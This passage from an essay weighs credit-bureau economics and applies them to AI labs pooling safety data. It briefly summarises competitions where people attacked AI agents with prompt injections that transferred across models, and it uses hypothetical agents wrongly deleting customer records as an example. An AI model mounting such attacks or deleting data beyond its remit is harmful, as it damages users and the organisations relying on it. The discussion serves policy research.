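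The first members also took a risk by handing over their files without knowing what they would get back. Wells Fargo said at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". But large lenders don't always go first. In Italy, local lenders started the first credit bureau in 1990 and national banks joined later, according to *The Impacts of Information Sharing on Competition in Lending Markets* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2014).

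### Using the records to enter new markets

After joining PayNet, lenders entered 20% more new markets a year than before, and the markets they chose had switching rates about one-sixth lower. But a lender might join because it already plans to expand, so this comparison can't show that the records caused these changes.

The 2018 version has a better test. Suppose lender A is already a member when lender C joins and adds its records of tractor loans in the Midwest. Lender B also finances tractors there but hasn't joined, so only A can read the new records. A boom in tractor lending would affect both A and B, but access to C's records would help only A.

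Liberti and colleagues found that when the number of contracts in the bureau's records for a market rose by one standard deviation, members increased their lending there by 7.4%. Nonmembers' lending did not change, and members did not expand in markets where the bureau had gained no new records. The effect was stronger in markets that were new to the lender, especially concentrated ones. This is good evidence that pooled records help outsiders overcome adverse selection. But these outsiders were established lenders adding another market, so it is weaker evidence about newly founded companies.

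Members also tended to expand into equipment similar to what they already financed. A lender that financed telecommunications equipment was more likely to move into computers and copiers than into railway or logging equipment, and sharing strengthened this tendency. A lender could learn an applicant's repayment history from the pool, but it still had to know what a used copier would sell for if the applicant defaulted.

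### Pressure on lenders outside the bureau

Lenders that had not joined began to lose customers faster. Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's chance of leaving a nonmember in any quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points. The market average was about 3% a quarter. At those rates, a lender would lose about 14 of every 100 such customers in a year instead of 11 or 12.

Nonmembers' market shares fell too. Liberti and colleagues put the loss at about one-eighth for each doubling of the bureau's membership in a lender's home markets, but their coefficient on the natural logarithm of membership, −0.128, implies a loss of 8.5% (2^−0.128 ≈ 0.915).

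These losses helped the bureau grow, because nonmembers joined sooner when more of their rivals were already members. Citibank had expected this in 2002, when it compared PayNet to shared ATM networks. A bank outside such a network is at a disadvantage, so nearly all banks end up joining. PayNet's early members therefore gained an advantage over other lenders, but the others could remove it by contributing their files and connecting their systems.

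The data leave out lenders that never joined, so every "nonmember" in the study is a lender that had not joined yet. If some lenders lost so many customers that they closed before joining, the study understates the harm to outsiders. If others did well on their private knowledge and never needed the bureau, it overstates the pressure to join.

### Concentration in the equipment market

PayNet's growth reduced concentration slightly. When membership in a market rose by one standard deviation, the HHI fell by 5.4% of a standard deviation, a barely statistically significant result. The combined share of the three largest lenders fell by 11.4% of a standard deviation.

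These results are for narrow markets, such as truck loans in one region. Nationally, the ten largest lenders in the sample made 60% of all loans by value in 2014, a share similar to that in 2002.

Local concentration can fall while national concentration stays the same. Suppose two lenders each have a monopoly on truck loans in one of two equal regions. Both join a bureau, and each wins half of the other's region. The HHI in each region falls from 10,000 to 5,000, and borrowers now have a choice. But each lender still has half of the national market, so the national HHI stays at 5,000. PayNet may have worked partly in this way, by helping large and medium-sized lenders move into each other's territory.

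The study also calculates market shares only among lenders that eventually joined. A new company that took customers from all of them but never joined would not appear in the index.

### Which borrowers got better offers?

In the PayNet study, a borrower counts as switching if it stops dealing with a lender, whether or not it finds another, so some of the extra departures may be firms that their lenders dropped. Once a borrower's file was in the bureau, its total credit rose by 8.6% if it had paid reliably, but fell by 9.7% if it had been more than 30 days late with a payment in the previous three years. The average number of lenders per borrower rose by 5.2%, so the bureau brought new offers as well as refusals.

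*Does Credit Reporting Lead to a Decline in Relationship Lending?* (Sutherland, 2018) also used lenders' staggered entry into the bureau and found that sharing made it easier for firms to change lenders. The effect was strongest for firms that were young, small or had never defaulted. Young and small firms have little public history, so their existing lender's private knowledge is worth more. But sharing also made lenders less committed to their customers. They began new relationships with shorter contracts and became less willing to finance customers who had fallen behind on payments.

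*Sharing information in the credit market* (Doblas-Madrid and Minetti, 2013) reports that information sharing reduced late payments and defaults, especially among firms that lenders knew little about. This supports the models in which shared records make borrowers more careful. It doesn't show which lenders gain market share, because fewer defaults save money for both incumbents and entrants.

A study of credit cards in Chile shows what happens when lenders can see more than defaults on their rivals' loans. Chilean banks share full records with one another, while retailers that issue cards share only the names of defaulters. In May 2015, one of the largest retailers sold its card business to a bank, which brought its customers' full records into the banks' system. Other banks, which had known only whether a customer of this retailer had defaulted, could now also see her credit limit and how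 much of it she used. In the terms of the earlier models, the sale added white information to a pool of black information.

*The Effects of Information on Credit Market Competition* (Foley, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) compared the retailer's customers with people who held other retailers' cards. After the sale, other banks raised the limits of the retailer's customers by about 4.5% of the average bank limit, while limits on retailers' cards rose by only about 1%. Among the retailer's customers, those who looked safer once their full records were visible gained about 5% more than the rest, as expected if banks were responding to the new information.

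The sale did not lead more of these customers to get a card from another bank, perhaps because cards were already common in Chile. It also had little effect on how much they borrowed. The banks competed by offering their existing customers more credit, which involved no switching between banks or entry by new ones.

The change was less favourable to newcomers. The retailer's card business began to choose wealthier new customers and give them higher starting limits. Foley and colleagues explain this by saying that a lender has less reason to risk lending to people it doesn't know if it can't profit later from private records about them. The same mechanism made full sharing reduce lending in Padilla and Pagano's second model.

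This explanation is hard to separate from the change of owner. A bank may prefer wealthier customers regardless of what its rivals can see. Foley and colleagues respond that retailers and banks across the market show the same difference in how they treat first-time borrowers, but retailers and banks differ in other ways too. The new customers were also not clearly safer. Their default rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence on other banks' limits is stronger because those banks did not change hands.

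### When lenders have no choice about sharing

PayNet's members chose when to join, so lenders with the most to lose could wait. A government can remove that choice by making reporting mandatory. In *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market*, Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira studied a change in the loan size at which lenders had to report to Brazil's public credit registry. The change brought in firms whose records had been private.

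According to Beck, safer firms moved to new lenders that charged them less, while risky firms were more likely to have to move to lenders that charged them more. A rise in switching can therefore include customers who were pushed out as well as those who found a better deal. The threat of losing firms also led existing lenders to lower their interest rates and ask for less collateral, though they shortened their loans, as lenders in the US bureau had done.

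Britain has a rule aimed more directly at large incumbents. Since 2016, its largest lenders to small businesses have had to give customers' credit records, with their permission, to designated credit reference agencies, which must offer the records to other lenders on equal terms. A large bank with a strong home market therefore can't delay sharing for years, as some of PayNet's late joiners did. The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of open banking, which Britain introduced less than two years later.

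Under open banking, a bank must share a customer's account records with another company if the customer asks. That company might use them to offer a loan or financial advice. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina et al., 2025) found that investment in financial technology firms rose after governments adopted open banking, and that in Britain open banking also helped small businesses begin borrowing from such firms. This evidence bears more directly on the entry of new companies than PayNet's does. However, more investment doesn't show that these firms gained market share, and governments may be more likely to adopt open banking where such firms are already growing.

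Giving customers control over their data can also hurt them. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) models competition between a bank and a financial technology lender. One problem is that lenders can take a refusal to share as a sign of risk. In the earlier market of 70 safe and 30 risky borrowers, a lender that couldn't tell them apart broke even at 17.6%. If nearly all the safe borrowers share their records, the lender will assume that anyone who refuses is risky and charge them close to 100%, including safe borrowers who just want privacy.

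In their model, even borrowers who share may end up worse off. Lenders compete hardest when they are about equally good at judging applicants. Suppose the new lender already has better software than the bank, and open banking then gives it the bank's records as well. The bank now faces the winner's curse and bids less aggressively, so the new lender gains market share and can raise its prices.

### Did whole banking systems become less concentrated?

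Jappelli and Pagano (1999), in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, compared 40 countries and found that bank lending relative to GDP was about twice as large where lenders shared information. It averaged 31% of GDP in the seven countries without sharing, 68% in those where lenders shared only black information and 66% in those where they shared both kinds.

Countries with bureaus were also richer and had stronger legal systems, which could explain much of the gap. After allowing for some of these differences, Jappelli and Pagano still estimated that sharing added over 20 percentage points. But lenders also have more reason to set up a bureau where lending is already high. Jappelli and Pagano tried to address this by using pre-1994 information about bureaus to explain lending in 1994 and 1995. That rules out bureaus created in response to lending in those two years, but not those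 created because a country's credit market had been large for decades.

Comparisons of concentration have the same problem. Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz, whose 2013 World Bank study Turner and colleagues summarise, found that private bureaus were less common in concentrated banking systems. A country where the top three banks held 93% of assets was 17.6 percentage points less likely to have a bureau than one where they held 60%. Countries with bureaus would therefore tend to have less concentrated banking even if the bureaus had no effect on it.

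Turner and colleagues reduced this problem by following the same 45 economies over time, all of which began sharing both black and white information between 1999 and 2011. Only their study and the PayNet study, of those covered here, estimate how sharing affected concentration.

| Study | Switching | Entry | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberti and colleagues, US equipment loans | More borrowers left their lenders | Existing lenders entered more markets | Fell slightly in narrow markets |
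| Sutherland, US business loans | Became cheaper | – | – |
| Foley and colleagues, Chilean credit cards | – (rival banks raised limits) | – | – |
| Beck and colleagues, Brazilian business loans | Safer firms moved to cheaper lenders, riskier firms to dearer ones | – | – |
| Babina and colleagues, open banking | Small firms began borrowing from new kinds of lender | Investment in financial technology firms rose | – |
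| Turner and colleagues, 45 economies | – | – | No clear change |

In the five years after the change, neither the average nor the median share of assets held by the three largest banks was ever more than about 2% above or 3.5% below its starting level. In countries where it was easy to start a bank, the top three lost about four percentage points over four years, then regained half of that in the fifth. Where entry was hard, their share rose by 2.5 points over five years. This pattern is consistent with sharing helping new banks only where they can enter the market, but none of the five-year changes was statistically significant, and a few extreme cases drove the averages.

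Turner and colleagues, who had help from an Australasian credit industry association, conclude that lenders' fear of losing market share is largely unfounded, and they urge reluctant lenders to reconsider. They also note that a bank can lose market share and still grow. If its share falls from 20% to 18% while total lending rises from 100 to 145, its own lending rises from 20 to about 26.

Finding no significant change is weaker evidence than their conclusion implies. In their most detailed estimate, the top three banks' share was 0.5 percentage points higher five or more years after sharing began, with a standard error of 1.8. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. A large change in the average country is unlikely, but the share could have risen or fallen modestly.

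The measure can also stay the same when the HHI changes. If the largest firm in the earlier four-firm market loses ten percentage points to the third-largest, the top three still hold 90%, while the HHI falls from 3,000 to 2,800. Because the figures cover only commercial banks' assets, they leave out lenders such as Chile's retailers and the truck makers that joined PayNet. If sharing helped such companies take business from banks, the top three banks' share of bank assets might not change.

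## Which credit-market results carry over to AI safety data?

Most credit-market results depend on a credit record describing someone outside the pool, whom rival lenders all want either to serve or to avoid. Only records of hostile users fit this description among the data that AI labs share. Rivals learn about the reporting lab itself from its incidents and test results, and they can also learn how far its research has got from a report of a dangerous new capability. Economists model these situations separately, and not all of the models predict that sharing helps entrants.

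### Records of hostile users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and fraudsters. Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it judged this appropriate, and published the cases partly to help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

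When one lab bans a user, that user can open an account with another lab, just as a borrower whom one bank rejects can apply to the next. This adverse selection affects small labs most. Suppose one in every 1,000 users is hostile. A leader with a million users bans its 1,000 hostile ones, and 100 of them move to an entrant with 10,000 users. The entrant's hostile users increase from 10 to 110, or from 0.1% to about 1.1% of its users. If the same 100 had moved to another lab with a million users, the share there would have risen only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

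Labs should also be more willing to share these records than banks are to share theirs, because a lab that reports hostile accounts loses no customers it wanted to keep, while a bank risks losing its safe borrowers.

For the same reason, this kind of sharing does less to help new firms enter the market. In credit, rivals can also use a list of defaulters to identify good borrowers. In the example, 99.9% of AI users are harmless, so a clean record adds almost nothing to what a lab would already assume about a user. An entrant can use the records to keep abusers out but not to find customers.

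The comparison has other weak points. A borrower has the same legal identity at every bank, while an attacker can return under a new name. Labs therefore need to share methods and technical traces as well as names, but attackers can change their methods once they notice. A lender bears the loss on a bad loan, whereas much of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the lab, so a lab may have less reason to look up the records. A user whom every lab has banned can still download an open-weight model and run it privately.

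### Weaknesses that many models share

A lab's red-team finding is useful to a rival only if the rival's model has the same flaw. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition to attack AI agents. The researchers tested attacks designed for one model on each of the others. Many worked, so the researchers concluded that models share underlying weaknesses and that different AI systems could fail together. However, attacks worked best on the model they were designed for, and OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B were among the models most vulnerable to attacks designed for other models.

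*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) examined the same question in a later competition. Participants could see which attacks had worked on one model and adapt them for another, which may make flaws look more widely shared than they are. This matters less for a pool, because a lab would also adapt a rival's finding before testing its own model. Successful attacks on every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, although many of those attacks may have exploited the same flaw.

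If two labs have the same weakness, one can tell the other without losing a customer or its own ability to fix the flaw. The closest economic model is by Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. Two firms sell competing products. Each first chooses how much to spend on security and how much to reveal about its weaknesses, and then sets its price. Firm *i* sells

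*q*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *b*₁*p*ᵢ + *b*₂*p*ⱼ + *B*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is its own price and *p*ⱼ its rival's. The larger *b*₂ is, the more readily customers switch between the two. *B*ᵢ is the change in demand that results from security spending and sharing, after allowing for the damage if shared information leaks. A firm's security costs also fall when its rival shares more.

In this model, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. Sharing is worth more when the products are closer substitutes, because better security makes buyers more confident in both products. The rival can then charge more, which reduces the pressure on the sharer's own price. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that the benefits rise with firm size.

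A firm has less incentive to share information that lowers a rival's cost per sale than information that lowers its fixed costs. A warning that saves a rival lab one month of red-teaming lowers a fixed cost and does not change its prices. The rival would be able to cut its prices if it learned a cheaper way to run a filter needed on every query. This suggests that labs will share lists of jailbreaks more freely than efficient ways to block them.

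Leaks are a larger danger with AI safety data than with credit data. A leaked jailbreak could harm the users of every model with the same flaw, whereas a leaked credit file harms one borrower and perhaps her bank. In January 2003, the computer security company NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing NGSS's findings to third parties who might include competitors. NGSS then cut its ties with CERT.

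Gal-Or and Ghose assume that sharing makes customers trust the whole industry more. But a lab that wins contracts by being the safest has less reason to help rivals repair their models, because it would lose its selling point. Their model has only two firms, both already in the market. Extending it to new entrants suggests that an entrant inside the pool would save money, while one outside would compete against firms whose costs had fallen.

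### A lab's own test results and incidents

When a lab reports that its own model failed a test or caused damage, its rivals learn about the lab itself. The closest theory dates from the 1980s, when economists studied whether competing producers would share information about demand and costs.

Which results carry over depends partly on how firms compete. They compete in quantity if they commit to an output and the price then adjusts, as when labs decide how much computing capacity to build. They compete in price if each posts a price and serves every customer who comes at that price, as when labs sell access to a model by the token.

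Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, studied two firms with private information about demand. If their products are substitutes, each firm does best to share its information when they compete on price and withhold it when they compete on quantity. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, also found that firms competing on quantity share nothing about demand, however closely their private information agrees. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that when each firm's information is about its own costs, the incentives reverse, and firms share under quantity competition but not under price competition. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, likewise found that firms competing on quantity share information about firm-specific uncertainty but not about common uncertainty.

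An invented example with two labs, A and B, shows why. Under quantity competition, the market price is 24 minus the labs' total output. Under price competition, each lab's sales are 24 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. In the demand case, the 24 is replaced by either 18 or 30, with equal chances, and only A will find out which. Production costs nothing, except that in the cost case each unit costs A either 0 or 6, with equal chances. Before A learns the actual value, it must decide whether it will tell B. The table gives A's average profit.

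| What A will learn | Quantity: A tells B | Quantity: A stays silent | Price: A tells B | Price: A stays silent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demand for both labs | 68 | 73 | 272 | 265 |
| A's own cost | 40 | 38.3 | 215.1 | 215.4 |

If B learns that demand is high, then under quantity competition it expands from 8 units to 10, taking sales from A when the market is at its best. Under price competition, B raises its price from 16 to 20, which helps A. If B instead learns that A's cost is low, then under quantity competition it expects A to produce a lot and cuts its own output from 9 to 8, leaving more of the market to A. Under price competition, B expects A to charge less and lowers its own price slightly, which hurts A when it has most to gain from each sale. This last effect is very small in this example.

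Raith's *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly* (1993, published in 1996) brought most of these findings into one theory. In Currarini and Feri's account of it, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a firm gains when rivals better understand its position. Helping rivals understand their own positions helps the firm under price competition and hurts it under quantity competition. Their profit formula has no term for how a rival's price changes the cost of serving a firm's customers, so it doesn't cover the case where Gal-Or found that firms with private costs don't share information.

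One AI incident can give a lab information about both common demand and its own costs. If an agent deletes a bank's records, the lab may learn that banks everywhere are about to cancel their orders and that its own model needs expensive extra monitoring. Since labs compete on both token prices and computing capacity, the theory gives no single prediction about whether they will share. It does give a reason to worry if they stay silent, because Vives found that when firms selling substitutes compete on quantity, their choice about whether to share is never the best one for society.

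In these models, firms choose a policy before they know what their data will contain. A lab usually decides whether to share a result after seeing it. Currarini and Feri describe how disclosure can then spread if others can verify the information. The firm with the lowest costs reveals them to look strong, the next-best firm follows so that nobody mistakes it for a worse one, and eventually only the worst stays silent. Labs could end up publishing good test scores in the same way. But this can fail when rivals can't tell whether a firm has any information, and a lab that publishes no score may not have run the test. Credit bureaus largely avoid this problem because banks routinely report all their loans, good and bad.

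A reciprocity rule, under which only contributors may read the pool, changes the calculation, because a lab that stays silent also loses its rivals' data. For information about common demand, Currarini and Feri report that an industry-wide pool then raises profits if

*ε*/*δ* < 2/(*n* + 1).

Here *n* is the number of firms. Under quantity competition, *ε*/*δ* is how much a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price, divided by how much the firm's own extra unit lowers it. The ratio is 1 for identical products, so the condition fails. For the condition to hold, the ratio must be below about 0.67 with two firms and about 0.29 with six. Under price competition, the ratio is negative and firms always gain from pooling.

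A small group may gain from sharing data where an industry-wide pool would not. Currarini and Feri found that pairs of firms can profit from exchanging data about demand even when their products are identical. If the errors in firms' private information are correlated, two firms that share data can also better predict what outsiders will do, while the outsiders learn nothing. The gain is larger when more firms are outside the group. PayNet's early members had a similar advantage over other lenders, but theirs came from finding better customers rather than from predicting their rivals.

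None of these models includes regulators, courts or frightened customers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or competitive disadvantage, so labs may keep an incident private even where the theory predicts they would share it.

### Findings about new capabilities

A lab that warns others of a dangerous capability also shows them how advanced the leading models are. The Forum limits how members use such reports, but it can't stop them from learning that a rival has reached that capability.

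*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) examines how knowing rivals' positions affects safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so *e* measures enmity. When *μ* is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

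If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. In that case, with *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk. In all three cases, *s* can't exceed 1.

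The overall risks for two teams follow from their formulas:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Labs already know roughly how capable their own models are, so pooling would move them from the middle column to the last. That raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing can therefore make a race safer than private knowledge does, although they are known for the conclusion that information increases danger.

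Adding competitors also raises the risk, from 42% with two teams to 67% with five in the first row with everything public. A credit-data pool that helps a new bank enter generally benefits borrowers, but a safety-data pool that brings another lab to the frontier could make everyone less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

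Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. In their model of two states, a state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they discover that they are close. The first effect outweighs the second unless small leads are highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

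Today's AI market looks less like an all-or-nothing race, because customers also buy cheaper models that are a few months behind. It would become more like one if the first lab to automate AI research could use that lead to pull permanently ahead. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally capable, and race models predict that public knowledge has the worst effects when competitors are evenly matched.

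In both of these models, teams choose their safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can instead change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year.

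To slow down, each firm needs to know that the other is doing the same. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, finds that when disaster risk is high and firms can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, each may carry on, hoping the other will stop first. Sharing capability findings early could therefore make a joint slowdown easier. But firms that stand to lose little from a disaster race even when each can see exactly what the other is doing.

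The rivalry also affects what an entrant does when it learns how far behind it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard will hold back a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous one.

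In these models, whether rivals' positions are public or private is fixed by assumption. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lets a lab decide whether to reveal verified evidence of danger. A warning helps others prepare, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced labs with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

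Rivals respond to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is less clear whether safety warnings have the same effect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

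A confidential channel to the people who can fix the danger reduces the problem. When Ding adds one to the example, 31% of advanced labs and 33% of the others report, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The channel works because the rival can't see the reports. In a pool such as the Forum's, rivals are among the readers, so sharing capability findings there would work more like a public warning.

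The table compares the predictions for all four kinds of data.

| Data | Closest economic model | Willingness to share | Effect on entrants | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of hostile users | Banks that share defaults | High, because labs don't want these users | Members can keep abusers out, while outsiders attract more of them | Attackers change identity, and much of the harm falls on others |
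| Weaknesses common to many models | Gal-Or and Ghose on security flaws | Fairly high, but lower if leaks are likely or a lab competes on safety | Members save money, and outsiders face rivals with lower costs | The model has two established firms and no entrant |
| A lab's own test results and incidents | Vives, Gal-Or and Raith on competing producers | Mixed: depends on whether the news is about demand or costs, and on how labs compete | A small closed group can gain an advantage over outsiders | Labs often see the result before deciding, and regulators and courts may react |
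| New capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues and later race models, with Ding on warnings | Low, especially for advanced labs | Capable entrants learn what to pursue, but those far behind may cut safety | Labs compete for many customers over time, not for one prize |

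## Who gains more from shared incidents and red-team findings, leaders or entrants?

Gal-Or and Ghose's model explains why two established firms might tell each other about their weaknesses, but it doesn't show how the gains would divide between a leader and an entrant. In an invented example, a leader knows 80 types of failure in AI models and an entrant knows 20, with 10 on both lists. A type of failure might be a family of jailbreaks or a way agents wrongly delete files. Finding one costs either lab $1 million.

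If both labs pool everything they know, the pool holds 80 + 20 − 10 = 90 types of failure. The entrant learns of 70 types that would have cost it $70 million to find, while the leader learns of 10, worth $10 million.

A lab still has to fix the failures it learns about. Suppose the entrant learns of 70 new failures and can fix 40% of them, while the leader learns of 10 and can fix 90%. The entrant makes 28 new repairs and the leader makes 9. But a repair protects more people at a larger lab. If the leader has ten times as many users, and each repair is worth ten times as much to it, the leader gains more overall.

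| | Entrant | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures known before pooling | 20 | 80 |
| Failures learned from the pool | 70 | 10 |
| Share it can fix | 40% | 90% |
| New repairs | 28 | 9 |
| Value of each repair | 1 | 10 |
| **Total value** | **28** | **90** |

The leader gains more here if it has more than about three times as many users as the entrant (28/9 ≈ 3.1). If the two labs were equally good at repairs, the leader would need more than seven times as many.

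Total value shows how much each lab would pay to join the pool, but it is a poor guide to which lab will win customers, because customers care how safe each model is, not how many other people use it. If each lab fixes the same share of its rival's findings as of its own, the leader starts with 72 repairs and the entrant with 8. After pooling they have 81 and 36, so the gap falls from 64 to 45. The pool can therefore be worth more to the leader than to the entrant and still make the entrant a stronger competitor. The gap shrinks as long as the entrant can fix more than about 13% of what it learns from the pool.

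Treating all failures as equal probably understates the entrant's gain. Labs are likely to find the common failures first, so the leader's 10 new ones may be rare, while the entrant's 70 include many that its users would soon encounter. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) mentions a similar result from the economist Joshua Gans, that lagging firms can benefit more than leaders from learning from user data if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

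### Can a small lab use what it learns?

The 40% and 90% in the example stand for absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. Firms build it partly as a by-product of their own research, and earlier studies had found that firms that did their own research made better use of outside information.

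Some of their evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In another, almost all the students wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

A lab needs little skill to block the exact prompts on a list of jailbreaks, but an attacker can reword them. To stop the reworded versions, engineers have to work out why the originals succeeded, change the model or its filters, and check that it still answers legitimate questions.

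Hiring one expert to read the pool would not solve this for an entrant. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers" who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues, but the colleagues also need enough background to use it. They also warn that a firm that doesn't invest in a subject early may be unable to build the skill later. A pool is therefore a poor substitute for an entrant's own red team, because a lab learns to use other people's findings by doing its own red-teaming. PayNet's lenders were similarly limited, expanding mainly into equipment like the kinds they already financed.

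This evidence, which comes from students and other industries, supports the direction of the adjustment but not its size. The rates of 40% and 90% are guesses, and the entrant's could be much higher if its staff have done the work before. Korinek and Vipra note that new labs often have to hire from the market leaders, at a premium, and that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A lab staffed this way starts with much of a leader's know-how.

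The leader's rate could also be below 90%. Cohen and Levinthal describe how a group with a highly specialised shared language can become closed to outside ideas, a problem known as "not invented here". A large lab might overlook an unusual failure that a start-up reports, particularly if the large lab's own tests have never produced anything similar.

### Why a repair is worth more to a larger firm

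In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm's profit before security spending is *b*₁*p*², where *p* is its price, and its sales are *q* = *b*₁*p*. If better security lets the firm raise its price by a small amount Δ*p*, its profit rises by about 2*q*Δ*p*, so a firm with ten times the sales gains ten times as much from the same price rise. The value of 10 in the table comes from this reasoning, although a lab's sales may not be proportional to its number of users.

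Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that larger firms will invest more in security and share more information about it. This helps entrants that join the pool, because the leader holds most of the findings they need.

In one model, an incumbent commits to a level of security and sharing before an entrant chooses its own. The incumbent shares more than it would if both chose at the same time, because it expects the entrant to respond by sharing more too. The extra sharing softens price competition, and both firms earn more. A pool could therefore help an entrant while weakening price competition. But the model assumes that the entrant joins the market, so it can't show whether the incumbent's advantage from moving first would keep a newcomer out.

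In the main model, both firms are equally good at using shared information. In preliminary work without that assumption, Gal-Or and Ghose found that the firm that uses it better may have less reason to share. In the example, that firm is the leader. If the leader reveals only 35 of the 70 failures that the entrant lacks, the entrant's new repairs fall from 28 to 14. That is still more than the leader's 9, so the gap between them shrinks, but by less than if the leader revealed all 70.

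### What small insurers gain from pooled losses

Insurers have to set prices before they know what claims will cost, so they have long pooled records of their losses. Using these records takes much less skill than using a red-team finding. Suppose 1% of policyholders make a claim each year. An insurer with 1,000 policies expects 10 claims, but the number typically varies by about 3, or 31%. An insurer with 100,000 policies expects 1,000 claims, with a typical variation of only about 3%. If both can read records covering a million policies, each can estimate the claim rate to within about 1%. Pooling therefore reduces the small insurer's typical error by 30 percentage points and the large insurer's by 2.

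The Insurance Services Office compiles such data in the United States. Testifying on its behalf to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Thompson (2006) said that the availability of pooled cost information can be crucial to an insurer's decision to enter or remain in a market. This is plausible, but the Office had an interest in defending its service, and the testimony is weak evidence about market shares.

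Hunter (2007), a critic of the industry, told the same committee that the Office was one of several "cartel-like" organisations, and accused them of signalling to insurers that it was time to cut back coverage on parts of the coast. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the same body can help a small insurer estimate its costs and help large ones act alike. Much depends on what it publishes, because a small insurer can set a price from loss data without being told what its rivals will charge. In 1990 the Office stopped issuing advisory rates and began publishing only expected losses, leaving each insurer to add its own expenses and profit, according to the Cato Institute's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*. The Congressional Research Service also reports that antitrust concerns had limited some kinds of cooperation, including mandatory advisory rates.

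AI incident records could serve a similar purpose if labs pooled data on how often each kind of failure occurs. Suppose agents with access to customer records wrongly delete some in one of every 2,000 deployments. A lab with 1,000 deployments has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure and may conclude that its agents are safe. A pool covering a million deployments would contain about 500 cases. Even a lab with few engineers could use the resulting failure rate to decide which product to delay or how much insurance to buy.

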